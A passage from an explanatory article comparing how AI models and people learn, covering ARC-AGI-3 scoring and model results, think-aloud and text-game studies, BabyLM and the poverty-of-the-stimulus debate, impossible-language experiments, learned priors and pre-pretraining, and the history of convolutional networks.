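- Some objects act on purpose and pursue goals.

The older ARC tests also allow counting and simple arithmetic. The ARC-AGI-3 games contain no letters, digits, pictures of real things such as keys, or conventions such as green for "go". This makes them similar to the version of the platform game in which Dubey and colleagues replaced the pictures with plain blocks.

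This limits the knowledge a player needs, but players can still use whatever else they know. People have years of experience with other games, and language models have what they learned in pretraining.

### From puzzles to games

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, shows about three pairs of small coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, uses the same format with rules that take several steps, and people need about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that an average online worker solves 77 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, and an average test-taker solves 60 percent of ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 now scores 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2,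 according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

Practice on similar puzzles may explain part of these scores. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used ARC's number code for colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt had not mentioned it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the new test, calls this strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training. It adds that a lab could generate millions of similar puzzles and train on the solutions.

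In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. In the game BP35, for example, the rules include that the player moves one cell to the left if that cell is clear, that gravity can point upwards, and that clicking a green support removes it. Later levels add rules or combine earlier ones.

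The designers tried to make blind trial and error useless. They aimed to accept only levels that random moves would solve at most once in 10,000 tries. They were less strict about the first level of each game, which teaches the controls. Random play beats the first level of LS20, for example, once in 355 tries.

### How the score works

An AI system's score for a level it completes is

(h / a)²

where h is the number of actions a typical person needed and a is the number the system needed. Only moves in the game count as actions. Reasoning, writing notes and running calculations are free.

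Squaring increases the penalty for wasted actions. A system that needs 100 actions where a person needed 10 gets 1 percent for the level rather than 10 percent. Each level is also weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. The table shows a made-up game with five levels.

| Level | Person's actions | AI system's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
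| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | not completed | 0% | 5 |

The weighted scores add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.75 + 2.56 = 4.81, and the weights add up to 15, so the score for the game is 32 percent. Without squaring, it would be 45 percent. The final result is the average of the scores for all games. To save money, the foundation stops a system once it has used five times as many actions on a level as the typical person.

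About ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize at first used the second-best of them to represent the typical person. Its paper *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation switched to the median player on each level because, in at least one game, a lucky early choice could save moves that reasoning could not. Suppose the people who completed a level needed 12, 15, 20, 26 and 40 actions. A system that needed 30 would score (15/30)² = 25 percent under the old rule and (20/30)² = 44 percent under the new one.

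The foundation also raised the maximum score for a level from 100 to 115 percent. Under the old limit, a player who did far better than the baseline on every level but one could not make up for the bad level. A game's score still cannot exceed the weighted share of its levels that the system completed, which is 10/15 or 67 percent in the example. Together, the two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

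ARC Prize describes the games as 100 percent solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people completed each one. Most attempts fail, even in the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. People completed 145 of 342 attempts at the public games, or 42 percent. The median for a level counts only the people who completed it, so on the last levels the "typical person" is better than the average member of the public.

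### From below 1 percent to 100 percent

When the test came out in March 2026, the best of the leading models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. A model that matched people on the first of five levels in every game and then got stuck would have scored 6.7 percent.

The foundation examined 160 runs by two slightly later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which also scored below 1 percent. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the models often identified what a single action did but could not combine such facts. In the game CD82, Opus 4.7 identified by its fourth step that one key turned a container and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never inferred that it had to line up the container and dip it to copy the picture in the corner. The models also misidentified new games as old ones. GPT-5.5 treated LS20 as Breakout,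 an arcade game with a ball and a paddle, and chose its actions accordingly.

Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 reached 7.8 percent in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent later that month. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard setup and 99.9 percent with its provider's memory features, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the foundation's December 4 results, which include newer models.

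| Model | Month of listing | Standard set-up | With memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it writes for later turns. The memory features also preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense the conversation when it gets long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported in July how much these features helped GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-6 Astra, memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Across reasoning settings, the model scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent in the standard set-up and at least 96.7 percent with the memory features.

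People remember what they were thinking one move ago, so the set-up with memory seems the fairer comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general settings open to every customer, but he rules out software made specially for the test. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, but still thinks a future system with general human-level intelligence should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up.

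### Fewer actions than people

With the memory features, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize acknowledges that before the launch, its staff expected machines to remain less efficient than people, because even a system that solved a game might have to explore far more than a person. They now describe an almost all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model that has worked out how a game operates generally needs about as many actions as people do.

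GPT-6 Astra's notes partly show how it did this. The model invented a shorthand for each game and used it to record the positions of objects, the rules and its plans. In one game with coloured bars that change length, its plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. Earlier models had written similar notes, but ARC Prize found GPT-6 Astra's more precise and compact.

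In a separate test, the model could also write and run code. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and later for moving patrols. It used another program to check its predictions against what happened in the game. Like EMPA, the hand-built agent that planned with explicit rules, it could then search through simulated moves instead of real ones.

The action count leaves out most of the resources behind this success, including money, pretraining and any practice on other games. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of its 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted. Chollet's definition takes account of both prior knowledge and experience, but the score measures only experience of the game itself. Keeping most games private prevents a model from memorising them, but a lab could still train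 a model on thousands of invented games of the same type, which the *ARC-AGI-3* paper lists as a risk. People have also played other games before, though far fewer than a lab could generate.

The games are also simpler than most real situations because they have fixed rules, a definite goal and no randomness. ARC Prize does not regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

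### What players think while they play

A list of moves does not show whether a player was testing an idea or just trying things. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, therefore asked people to say all their thoughts aloud while they played the 25 public games. They analysed 144 successful playthroughs by 64 people and compared them on most measures with 119 successful runs by language models. The models ran in harnesses, which are software that manages a model's memory and tools.

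| What the player did | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a rule before it first took effect | 4.0% of rules | 5.6–13.2% of rules |
| Compared the game to something familiar | 25.7% of runs | 21.8% of runs |
| Described a rule loosely | 50.0% of runs | 14.3% of runs |
| Explored without a hypothesis | 40.6% of information-seeking actions | 10.7% |
| Tested a hypothesis | 49.2% of information-seeking actions | 49.0% |

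The range for recognising rules early covers ten model set-ups, some without a harness, and includes some unsuccessful runs. One person, for example, recognised a rule early by guessing that a green spot was the goal before reaching it.

People and models both used their knowledge of familiar games. One person thought an object in BP35 was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, tried it and dropped the idea. One model compared a game to peg solitaire. GPT-5.5's mistake with Breakout shows the risk of such comparisons, which help only if the player drops them when the evidence goes against them.

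The clearest difference was that the models were more precise than people. One person described an enemy as following the player's path and planned to lead it on a detour, without working out how far behind it stayed. A model in the same game listed the five rows that a patrolling enemy visited and noted that its round trip took eight moves. People were also more willing to click on something just to see what would happen. Part of that difference may come from how the actions were classified, because 35.5 percent of the models' information-seeking actions combined several purposes and almost none of the people's did.

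Liu and colleagues included only people who completed the game, so the figures don't show why others fail, which is the more common result. They also told players to explain their thoughts in detail rather than finish quickly, so the number of actions these people took is a poor guide to how fast people learn. On average, people first showed signs of recognising a rule 90.8 actions after it first took effect, compared with 24.4 for models in harnesses. But people don't say everything they notice, while models write down much of their reasoning. This also affects the count of mistakes, which was 15 false conclusions for people and 593 for models. Each group later corrected about three quarters of its own.

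### Seeing, remembering or working out the rules

The very low scores of early 2026 could mean that the models were bad at learning, or that they had trouble reading a grid of 4,096 coloured cells. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) tested learning without the pictures. In each of its 70 games, the player sees a short string of characters and replies with a single character. The rules and the goal are again unknown. In one game the player has to discover that voles run away from beetles, and in another that lilies grow only on the graves of roses.

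Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in March, won 18 of the 70 games. On levels that both the model and people completed, the model took 46 steps on average and people took 49, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When Battleday and colleagues told the model the rules, it won 69 games, so its difficulty was in discovering the rules rather than using them.

Battleday and colleagues also turned five public ARC-AGI-3 games into text. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five, taking a median of 24 steps per level, compared with 23 for people. They take this as a sign that the original games are hard partly because they require visual perception.

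However, the comparison changed more than the pictures. The text versions could not reproduce the spatial parts of the puzzles exactly. The model also kept its reasoning from one move to the next, which alone can change the score a lot. The foundation's official tests in March did not allow this. The step counts come from the best run on each game, and all five games came from the easier public set.

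Other evidence suggests that seeing was not the main problem. In a variant of one ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent by itself and 97.1 percent with a harness from Duke University, although it received the pictures in the same format both times. The harness let the model use code to search its past moves. Code can also help a model read a grid, so the result does not rule out poor vision. But in CD82, Opus 4.7 correctly saw what the keys did and still failed to combine the facts.

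Most likely, the early models failed mainly at remembering and combining what they had found out, and poor vision made this worse. Better memory features cannot explain all the later progress, because the best score in the standard set-up also rose, from 0.5 percent in March to 81.2 percent in November.

The equal step counts in DiG-bench cover only the levels that Gemini 3.1 Pro completed, and it failed to win 52 of the 70 games, so they do not show that it learned as well as people. At least one person won each game at the first attempt, though many of these players were puzzle enthusiasts and some used pen and paper. Claude Opus 5, the strongest model tested on all the games, won 50. As in ARC-AGI-3, people and models differed much more in which games they could work out than in how many moves they needed once they had worked a game out.

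### Ordinary video games

ARC-AGI-3 leaves out most of what makes ordinary video games difficult, such as moving pictures, time pressure and long stretches of play. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and the gaming platform Steam. They had 106 people play ten games each, for two minutes per game, and had seven models play the same games. The models were too slow to play in real time, so the game paused every second while they chose their next actions.

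The best model scored 8.5 percent of the human median. This is a geometric mean, which very low scores pull down sharply. With a minimum score of 1 percent per game, a model that got 1 percent on 35 games and 27 percent on the other 65 would average 8.5 percent. The actual results were similar. Models made almost no progress on 30 to 40 percent of the games and reached 10 to 30 percent of the human score on most of the others.

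Slow reactions do not seem to be the main reason, because the models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games. They did worst on games that require memory, planning or learning how the game world works.

These results are consistent with the later success on ARC-AGI-3. The strongest models that Ying and colleagues tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, came before the ones that scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in March. The AI GameStore scores therefore show that earlier models were also weak at ordinary games, but not whether current models still are.

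### One puzzle and no pretraining

The models that now pass these tests all rely on a great deal of pretraining. CompressARC, a system by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, attempts the older ARC puzzles without any. As Chollet and colleagues describe it, the system starts a new network with only 76,000 random weights for each puzzle and trains it by gradient descent on that puzzle's examples. This takes about 20 minutes on an ordinary gaming graphics card. CompressARC solves 20 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4 percent of ARC-AGI-2.

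The network has only about three examples, so its answer depends almost entirely on its inductive bias. Much of CompressARC's bias comes from minimising the length of a complete description of the puzzle. Listing the cells of a 10 × 10 grid in ten colours takes 100 × log₂ 10, or about 332 bits. If every output grid is a mirror image of its input, a description that uses this rule needs far fewer bits than one that lists the cells. The network that gives the shortest description is therefore likely to encode the rule, and CompressARC takes that network's output for the unsolved grid as the answer.

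This is the same preference for short descriptions as in Solomonoff induction, but Liao and Gu replaced the search through programs with an error function that gradient descent can reduce step by step. The architecture also adds assumptions, such as that swapping two colours throughout a puzzle swaps them in the answer.

CompressARC shows that neural networks don't always need huge amounts of data. Its designers built in the assumptions that large models acquire in pretraining, and these were enough for it to solve a fifth of the puzzles. The average online worker solves almost four times as many. Larger networks without general pretraining have since done better. According to Faisal, one with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.7 percent on the public leaderboard for the harder ARC-AGI-2 in 2026.

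## Learning language from a child's amount of speech

CompressARC could learn a puzzle from about three examples because its designers built suitable assumptions into it. Children learn their first language from far fewer words than language models do, and linguists have argued since the 1960s about whether built-in assumptions explain this too. Researchers can now test parts of that argument with small language models.

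### Counting the words

By the age of five, children process sentences much as adults do and have heard about 50 million words, according to developmental studies cited in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). In his essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words in 18 years, based on about 2,000 words an hour for 16 waking hours a day. He puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

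| What the person has taken in | Amount | Ratio for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens | Ratio for 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words by age five | 50 million | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Words by adulthood | 200 million | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Words and sensory input by adulthood | 10–100 billion tokens | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |

The first two rows treat a word as one token. Many words take more than one, so the true ratios are slightly lower.

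Word counts leave out much of what children learn from. Children see what people are talking about, follow their gestures and get a response when they speak. Bazin and colleagues suggest that words from a television may therefore matter less than words from a parent. Researchers disagree about how much direct talk children need. Overheard speech seems to do little to help children learn English, but Tsimane children in Bolivia learn their language even though adults rarely speak to them. The counts also leave out evolution, which may have supplied some of a child's assumptions.

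The last row of the table uses Patel's rough estimate of sensory input. He doubts that this input explains the gap, because blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else. But most of them lack only one sense, and they still handle objects and interact with other people.

The ratios also compare different achievements. A leading model has learned from legal texts, computer code and dozens of languages, while a five-year-old has learned one or two languages. For a fairer comparison of how people and models learn grammar, researchers have to train models on about as many words as a child hears.

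### An argument from missing evidence

To turn "The dog is hungry" into a question, English speakers move "is" to the front: "Is the dog hungry?" A child could explain this with either of two rules:

- Linear rule: move the first "is" in the sentence.
- Hierarchical rule: move the "is" that belongs to the main clause.

The rules give different results when the sentence contains a relative clause, as in "The dog that is barking is hungry." The linear rule produces "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" and the hierarchical rule produces "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" In a 1987 experiment, Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama prompted children aged three to five to ask such questions, and the children never made the error that the linear rule predicts.

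Simple sentences fit both rules, just as the six bowls of oatmeal fit four rules about the other two. Noam Chomsky argued in 1965 that children could not find the right grammar from examples alone, and that innate constraints, which he called Universal Grammar, must rule out most alternatives. Linguists call this argument the poverty of the stimulus, because the speech children hear seems too poor to determine the grammar they learn.

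Crain, Paul Pietroski, Robert Berwick and others have defended the argument. Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz replied in 2002 that the supposedly missing sentences are not so rare. More recently, Steven Piantadosi, Richard Futrell, Kyle Mahowald and others have argued that language models refute the argument because they learn grammar without built-in rules specific to language. But trillions of words of training data include many of the sentences that children may hardly ever hear, so only models trained on far less data can test the argument.

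### The BabyLM competitions

In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, researchers train the best model they can on at most 10 million or 100 million words. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a further rule that models in the 100-million-word track may train on at most a billion words in total, counting repeats. That is still 20 times what a five-year-old has heard.

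The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences, such as "Only Bill would ever complain" and "Even Bill would ever complain." A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Bazin and colleagues compare the scores.

| Learner | Training text | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100 million words | 75% |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million words | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million words | 86% |
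| One person | – | about 90% |
| 20 people's combined answers | – | 96% |

GPT-BERT, which won the competition in 2024, is trained both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. Changes like these to the training task, or to the architecture, have worked best in the competition. Many teams have tried to imitate childhood by training models on easy sentences first, but an order chosen by people has not helped consistently.

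In 2025, some of the small models did about as well on BLiMP as a version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion weights. They still scored below both Llama and people on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. No new entry in the 100-million-word track beat GPT-BERT's average score on the language tasks. In the 10-million-word track, a model trained most on the words it predicted worst scored 58.3, just above GPT-BERT's 57.3.

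*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), a paper about a French model, reports that the best BLiMP-style score in any of the three languages in May was 80.75 percent, for English. Edman and Fraser later took first place in the track with a model that beat their baseline by 11 points, described in *Qwenfant* (2026). They used a large language model to summarise and translate the training text. The result shows that better text helps, but it is weak evidence about learning from a child's input, because the large model had learned from far more data.

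### Where small models fail

Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger is not always better*, conclude from the first competition that a model can learn robust grammar from a human amount of text, though not yet in the way humans do. Bazin and colleagues are more sceptical, because the average score hides failures on the constructions at the centre of the debate. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65 percent on a test of such constructions. It scored barely above chance on forming questions, and training on 50 million words did not help. Networks trained on transcripts of speech to children also failed to follow the hierarchical rule.

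These failures mean that the competition's models have not refuted the poverty of the stimulus argument. But Bazin and colleagues point out that the failures do not show that learners need a Universal Grammar, since another model without one might succeed.

Small models also differ from children in what helps them learn. GPT-2 got the same BLiMP score after training on 4.3 million words of conversations with children as after training on the same amount of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues suggest that children may differ from models because they have different inductive biases or use information that a transcript lacks, such as who is speaking. The order of learning can differ too. In one study summarised by Charpentier and colleagues, children first used "a", while models first learned "the".

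### Languages no one speaks

If children have innate constraints on grammar, there should be languages they cannot learn. Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in 2023 that language models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) tested this claim by training small GPT-2 models on English and on altered versions of it.

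| Alteration | Example or rule |
|---|---|
| Random shuffle | Every sentence gets a new random word order |
| Fixed shuffle | All sentences of the same length get the same new order |
| Local shuffle | Words change places only within small groups |
| Even-odd | "The old cat sleeps here" becomes "The cat here old sleeps" |
| Reversal | "The old cat sleeps here" becomes "here sleeps cat old The" |
| Counting | The verb's ending appears four words later: "She clean her very messy desk -s today" |

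They used perplexity to measure how well each model predicted new sentences in its own language. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. English had the lowest perplexity throughout training. The random shuffle had the highest, followed by the fixed shuffles and then the local ones. Reversed English was close to normal English, and the counting languages were closer still.

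The random shuffle is poor evidence of a preference for human-like languages, because it destroys information and would be harder for any learner. The fixed shuffle is better evidence because it is fully reversible, so an ideal predictor would do as well on it as on English. GPT-2 did much worse on the shuffled text, which reveals a bias. Kallini and colleagues attribute the bias to information locality, the tendency of words that predict each other to be close together in real languages.

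*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) repeated the experiment with nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and with some new alterations. In most cases GPT-2 learned the altered language about as easily as the original, and sometimes more easily. Its scores also varied much more between real languages than between a language and its altered versions.

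Other critics question what the original comparison measured. Jeffrey Bowers argues in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) that models learn several impossible languages easily, which counts against them as models of human learning. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) calls the ranking of the languages arbitrary, because no theory determines how much more impossible one is than another. In the counting experiment, even the control language puts the ending straight after the verb, a rule that requires no knowledge of phrases. Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that the experiment therefore does not compare impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on phrase structure.

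Information locality, the tendency for related words to be close together, can explain some of the conflicting results. Swapping neighbouring words breaks up phrases but keeps related words close, so it should hardly affect a learner that is sensitive only to distance. GPT-2 seems to favour locality, as human languages do, but there is little sign that it prefers hierarchical rules, which fits the small models' trouble with questions. The evidence about people is also limited, and comes largely from brain scans in which the language areas become less active as people process impossible structures.

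### Putting a preference into the starting weights

Researchers can also give a network a preference for certain grammars and see how much data this saves. McCoy and Griffiths did this in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025). They took the preference from a Bayesian learner, a program that uses Bayes' rule to choose between possible grammars.

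The grammars describe formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. One such language contains AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. If A stands for a preposition and B for a noun phrase, the pattern resembles "under the vase on the table in the library". The prior favours languages with short descriptions. McCoy and Griffiths transferred it to a network as follows:

1. Draw a language at random from the Bayesian learner's prior, and generate training and test strings from it.
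2. Copy the network, and train the copy on the training strings by gradient descent.
3. Measure the copy's errors on the test strings.
4. Adjust the original network's weights so that a new copy, after the same training, would make fewer errors.
5. Discard the copy and start again with another language.

Suppose a network has one weight, which should be 4 for one language and 6 for another. Training from 0 takes a long time for either language. The procedure would move the starting weight towards 5, so that training could reach either value in a few small steps. In the real experiment, the network went through 25,000 rounds.

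McCoy and Griffiths then tested the specially prepared network on 56 languages that had not been used to prepare it. It performed nearly as well as the Bayesian learner, while an ordinary network with the same architecture needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian learner to do equally well. The prepared network was also much faster, taking at most two and a half minutes per language, while the Bayesian learner took between one minute and seven days.

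The gains on English were far smaller. After training on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children, the prepared network had a perplexity of 19.67, compared with 19.75 for the ordinary one. Preparation helped most with a small network trained on one thirty-second of the text, lowering its perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2. The prepared network was also better at sentences that repeat a structure inside itself, as in "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen". Its training on formal languages had included this kind of repetition.

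In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Well and colleagues (2026) deny that the network has acquired a prior. A Bayesian learner weighs its prior against the data throughout, whereas starting weights affect only where training begins. McCoy and Griffiths stopped training on each new language after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues trained the network for longer, it overfitted, and its errors on new strings grew.

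They also found that the original score covered only the 25 most frequent strings of each language, many of which are in the training data. In one of the languages, each string is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings with up to 16 As, the network could tell where a string should end if it had up to 38 As, but it failed on all longer strings. The Bayesian learner had found the rule, which works for any length. The tenfold saving therefore applies mainly to short, common strings. It is still a large effect, and it comes from the starting weights alone, because the two networks learned each new language in the same way.

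### Brackets before English

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) briefly trained transformers on a formal language before training them on English, instead of searching for good starting weights. They compared four formal languages for this first step, which researchers call pre-pretraining.

| Language | Example | Effect on learning English |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of bracket, nested | ((())) | Helped |
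| Several kinds, nested | ([{}]) | Helped more |
| Several kinds, free to cross | ([{])} | Helped most |
| A string and its copy | 123123 | Did not help |

Brackets resemble grammar because each opening bracket needs a matching one later. In "The dogs that chased the cat are tired", the verb "are" has to match "dogs" across the words in between. Hu and colleagues think the best language for this purpose has such nested links and is simple enough for a transformer to learn in a way that works on longer strings.

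A model with a billion weights normally reached a certain prediction error after 1.63 billion tokens of English. When it was first trained on about 30 million tokens of crossing brackets, it reached the same error after 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33 percent fewer. It also did better on BLiMP. In tests with a smaller model, training first on random strings made later learning worse, so the benefit did not come simply from extra training. Strings that imitated the brackets' short-range statistics but not their matching rule helped less than the real brackets.

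Hu and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the network. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that connect different positions in a text, and the researchers identified the ones that mattered most for the brackets. After training on English, a network reduced to these heads predicted text and judged grammar better than one reduced to the same number of randomly chosen heads. The network had apparently reused some of what it learned from brackets.

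In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) trained models on piano music, artificial grammars and other patterns before training them on English, Dutch and Chinese. With the best of these patterns, models reached the same prediction error using about 60 percent as many tokens, counting the extra training. But scores on language tests did not reliably improve, and extra English text lowered the prediction error much more than any of the patterns. Unlike in Hu and colleagues' experiment, even random numbers gave a small benefit, so some of the gain may be unrelated to grammar.

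### Better assumptions or a better way of learning?

People might need less data because they start with better assumptions, or because their brains learn more from each example. A larger network is one possible way to learn more from each example, and Patel uses a scaling law to estimate how much it would save. The law comes from the 2022 Chinchilla paper by researchers at DeepMind:

error = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

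N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. When developers split a fixed amount of computing optimally between N and D, the term for weights is about 0.82 times the term for data. An infinitely large network would remove the term for weights, so the term for data could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the error, which would cut the data needed by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to 10 and concludes that people must be on "a different scaling curve altogether".

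The law describes networks trained in the usual way, and other training methods might follow a different one. Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, proposes that brains act like enormously oversized networks that learn in large steps from small, varied data. Such a network would perform badly for most of its training and memorise little, but would eventually generalise well. Gwern thinks the idea is unlikely to be correct.

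Patel also argues that missing background knowledge cannot be the whole explanation. An educated person can learn a new programming language without being taught by a hundred professors, but developers give pretrained models huge numbers of expert examples for each new skill. Yet leading models can learn ARC-AGI-3 games in about as few actions as people, without changing their weights. Patel's argument is therefore strongest for learning that changes the weights.

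For grammar, the evidence points more towards starting assumptions. Models get most of the way to human scores on BLiMP with 10 to 100 million words, so the gap is far smaller than the ratio of a million suggests. GPT-2 also got no better at forming questions when it was given five times as much text, though a learner that was merely slow should have improved. It seems to need either a different bias or enough examples to overcome the one it has. But attempts to supply a better bias have reduced the data needed on real language by at most about 40 percent, so nobody has yet shown that starting assumptions could close the whole gap.

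The two explanations overlap, because pretraining can give a model a new way of learning. Charpentier and colleagues found that BabyLM models could not reliably learn a task from examples in their prompt. They cite earlier work in which the attention heads needed for this appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or at least 50 times as many words as a five-year-old has heard. The extra data therefore gives a large model, among other things, the ability to learn from a few examples, which children have after hearing far fewer words.

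## Convolutional networks and the visual cortex

Researchers are still looking for a starting assumption that would let a model learn a language without most of the data it now needs. For images, engineers have had a very good one since the 1980s, called convolution, which came from research on the brains of cats.

### From model neurons to reading digits

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts proposed a simplified model of a nerve cell. The cell is either on or off, and it turns on when enough of its inputs are on, unless an inhibiting input is on. Networks of these cells could compute any formula of basic logic, but their connections were fixed, so they could not learn. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, whose connection weights change after a wrong answer. As Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) recount in *Scaling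 MLPs*, his version with extra layers left the weights of those layers at their random starting values. In 1965 Alexey Ivakhnenko found a way to train such layers, and in 1967 Shun'ichi Amari proposed using stochastic gradient descent.

This work borrowed only the general idea of many simple, connected units. A more specific idea came from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who recorded the activity of single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats around 1960. Many cells responded only to a line or edge at a certain angle, in a small part of the cat's field of view. Simple cells, as Hubel and Wiesel called them, responded only when the line was in an exact position, while complex cells responded to it anywhere in a somewhat larger area. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that each complex cell receives signals from several simple cells that respond to the same angle in slightly different positions.

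The Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built this arrangement into a network called the neocognitron in 1980. Layers that detect patterns alternate with layers that tolerate small shifts. Each pattern has a detector at every position in the image, and all the detectors for one pattern have the same weights. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train a network of this type to read handwritten digits from US zip codes. It had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 separate weights, because many connections shared a weight. LeNet, the network in the first guess-and-check experiments, is a later version of this network.

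The shared weights were partly an engineering shortcut. In a brain, each cell has its own connections, and no known process keeps them equal to those of a cell elsewhere in the cortex. xcorr's neuroscience blog post *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?* (2021) calls weight sharing a crude approximation of how the cortex is laid out.

### What convolution assumes

A convolutional layer uses small grids of weights called filters. It places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it and adds up the results. It then repeats this at every other position, and the sums form a new grid.

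For example, a filter with the weights −1 and 1, applied along a row of pixels that changes from dark to light (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), gives the output 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. The 1 marks the edge. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, so does the 1. The network does not have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each position.

Convolution therefore builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern has the same meaning anywhere in the image. The table shows how many weights each assumption removes from a layer that turns a 32 × 32 greyscale image into a grid of the same size.

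| Connections | Assumption | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Every output to every pixel | None about images | 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 |
| Every output to its own 3 × 3 patch | Nearby pixels belong together | 1,024 × 9 = 9,216 |
| The same, with one shared filter | A pattern also means the same anywhere | 9 |

The second row includes connections to a border of blank pixels around the image. Real layers use many filters because each filter detects only one pattern. With 64 filters, the convolutional layer has 576 weights, while a fully connected layer with as many outputs would have 67 million.

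A fully connected layer can do everything a convolutional layer can. Convolution is the special case in which most of the weights are zero and the rest repeat the same few values, as Bachmann and colleagues explain. But a fully connected network would have to learn this pattern from data. If it has seen cats only on the left side of pictures, nothing in its design makes it recognise one on the right, just as a learner with no preference among the rules can infer nothing about the seventh bowl of oatmeal from the first six.

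Rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way leaves the task exactly as hard for a fully connected network, but a convolutional network does much worse because neighbouring pixels are no longer related.

### Replacing the assumption with data

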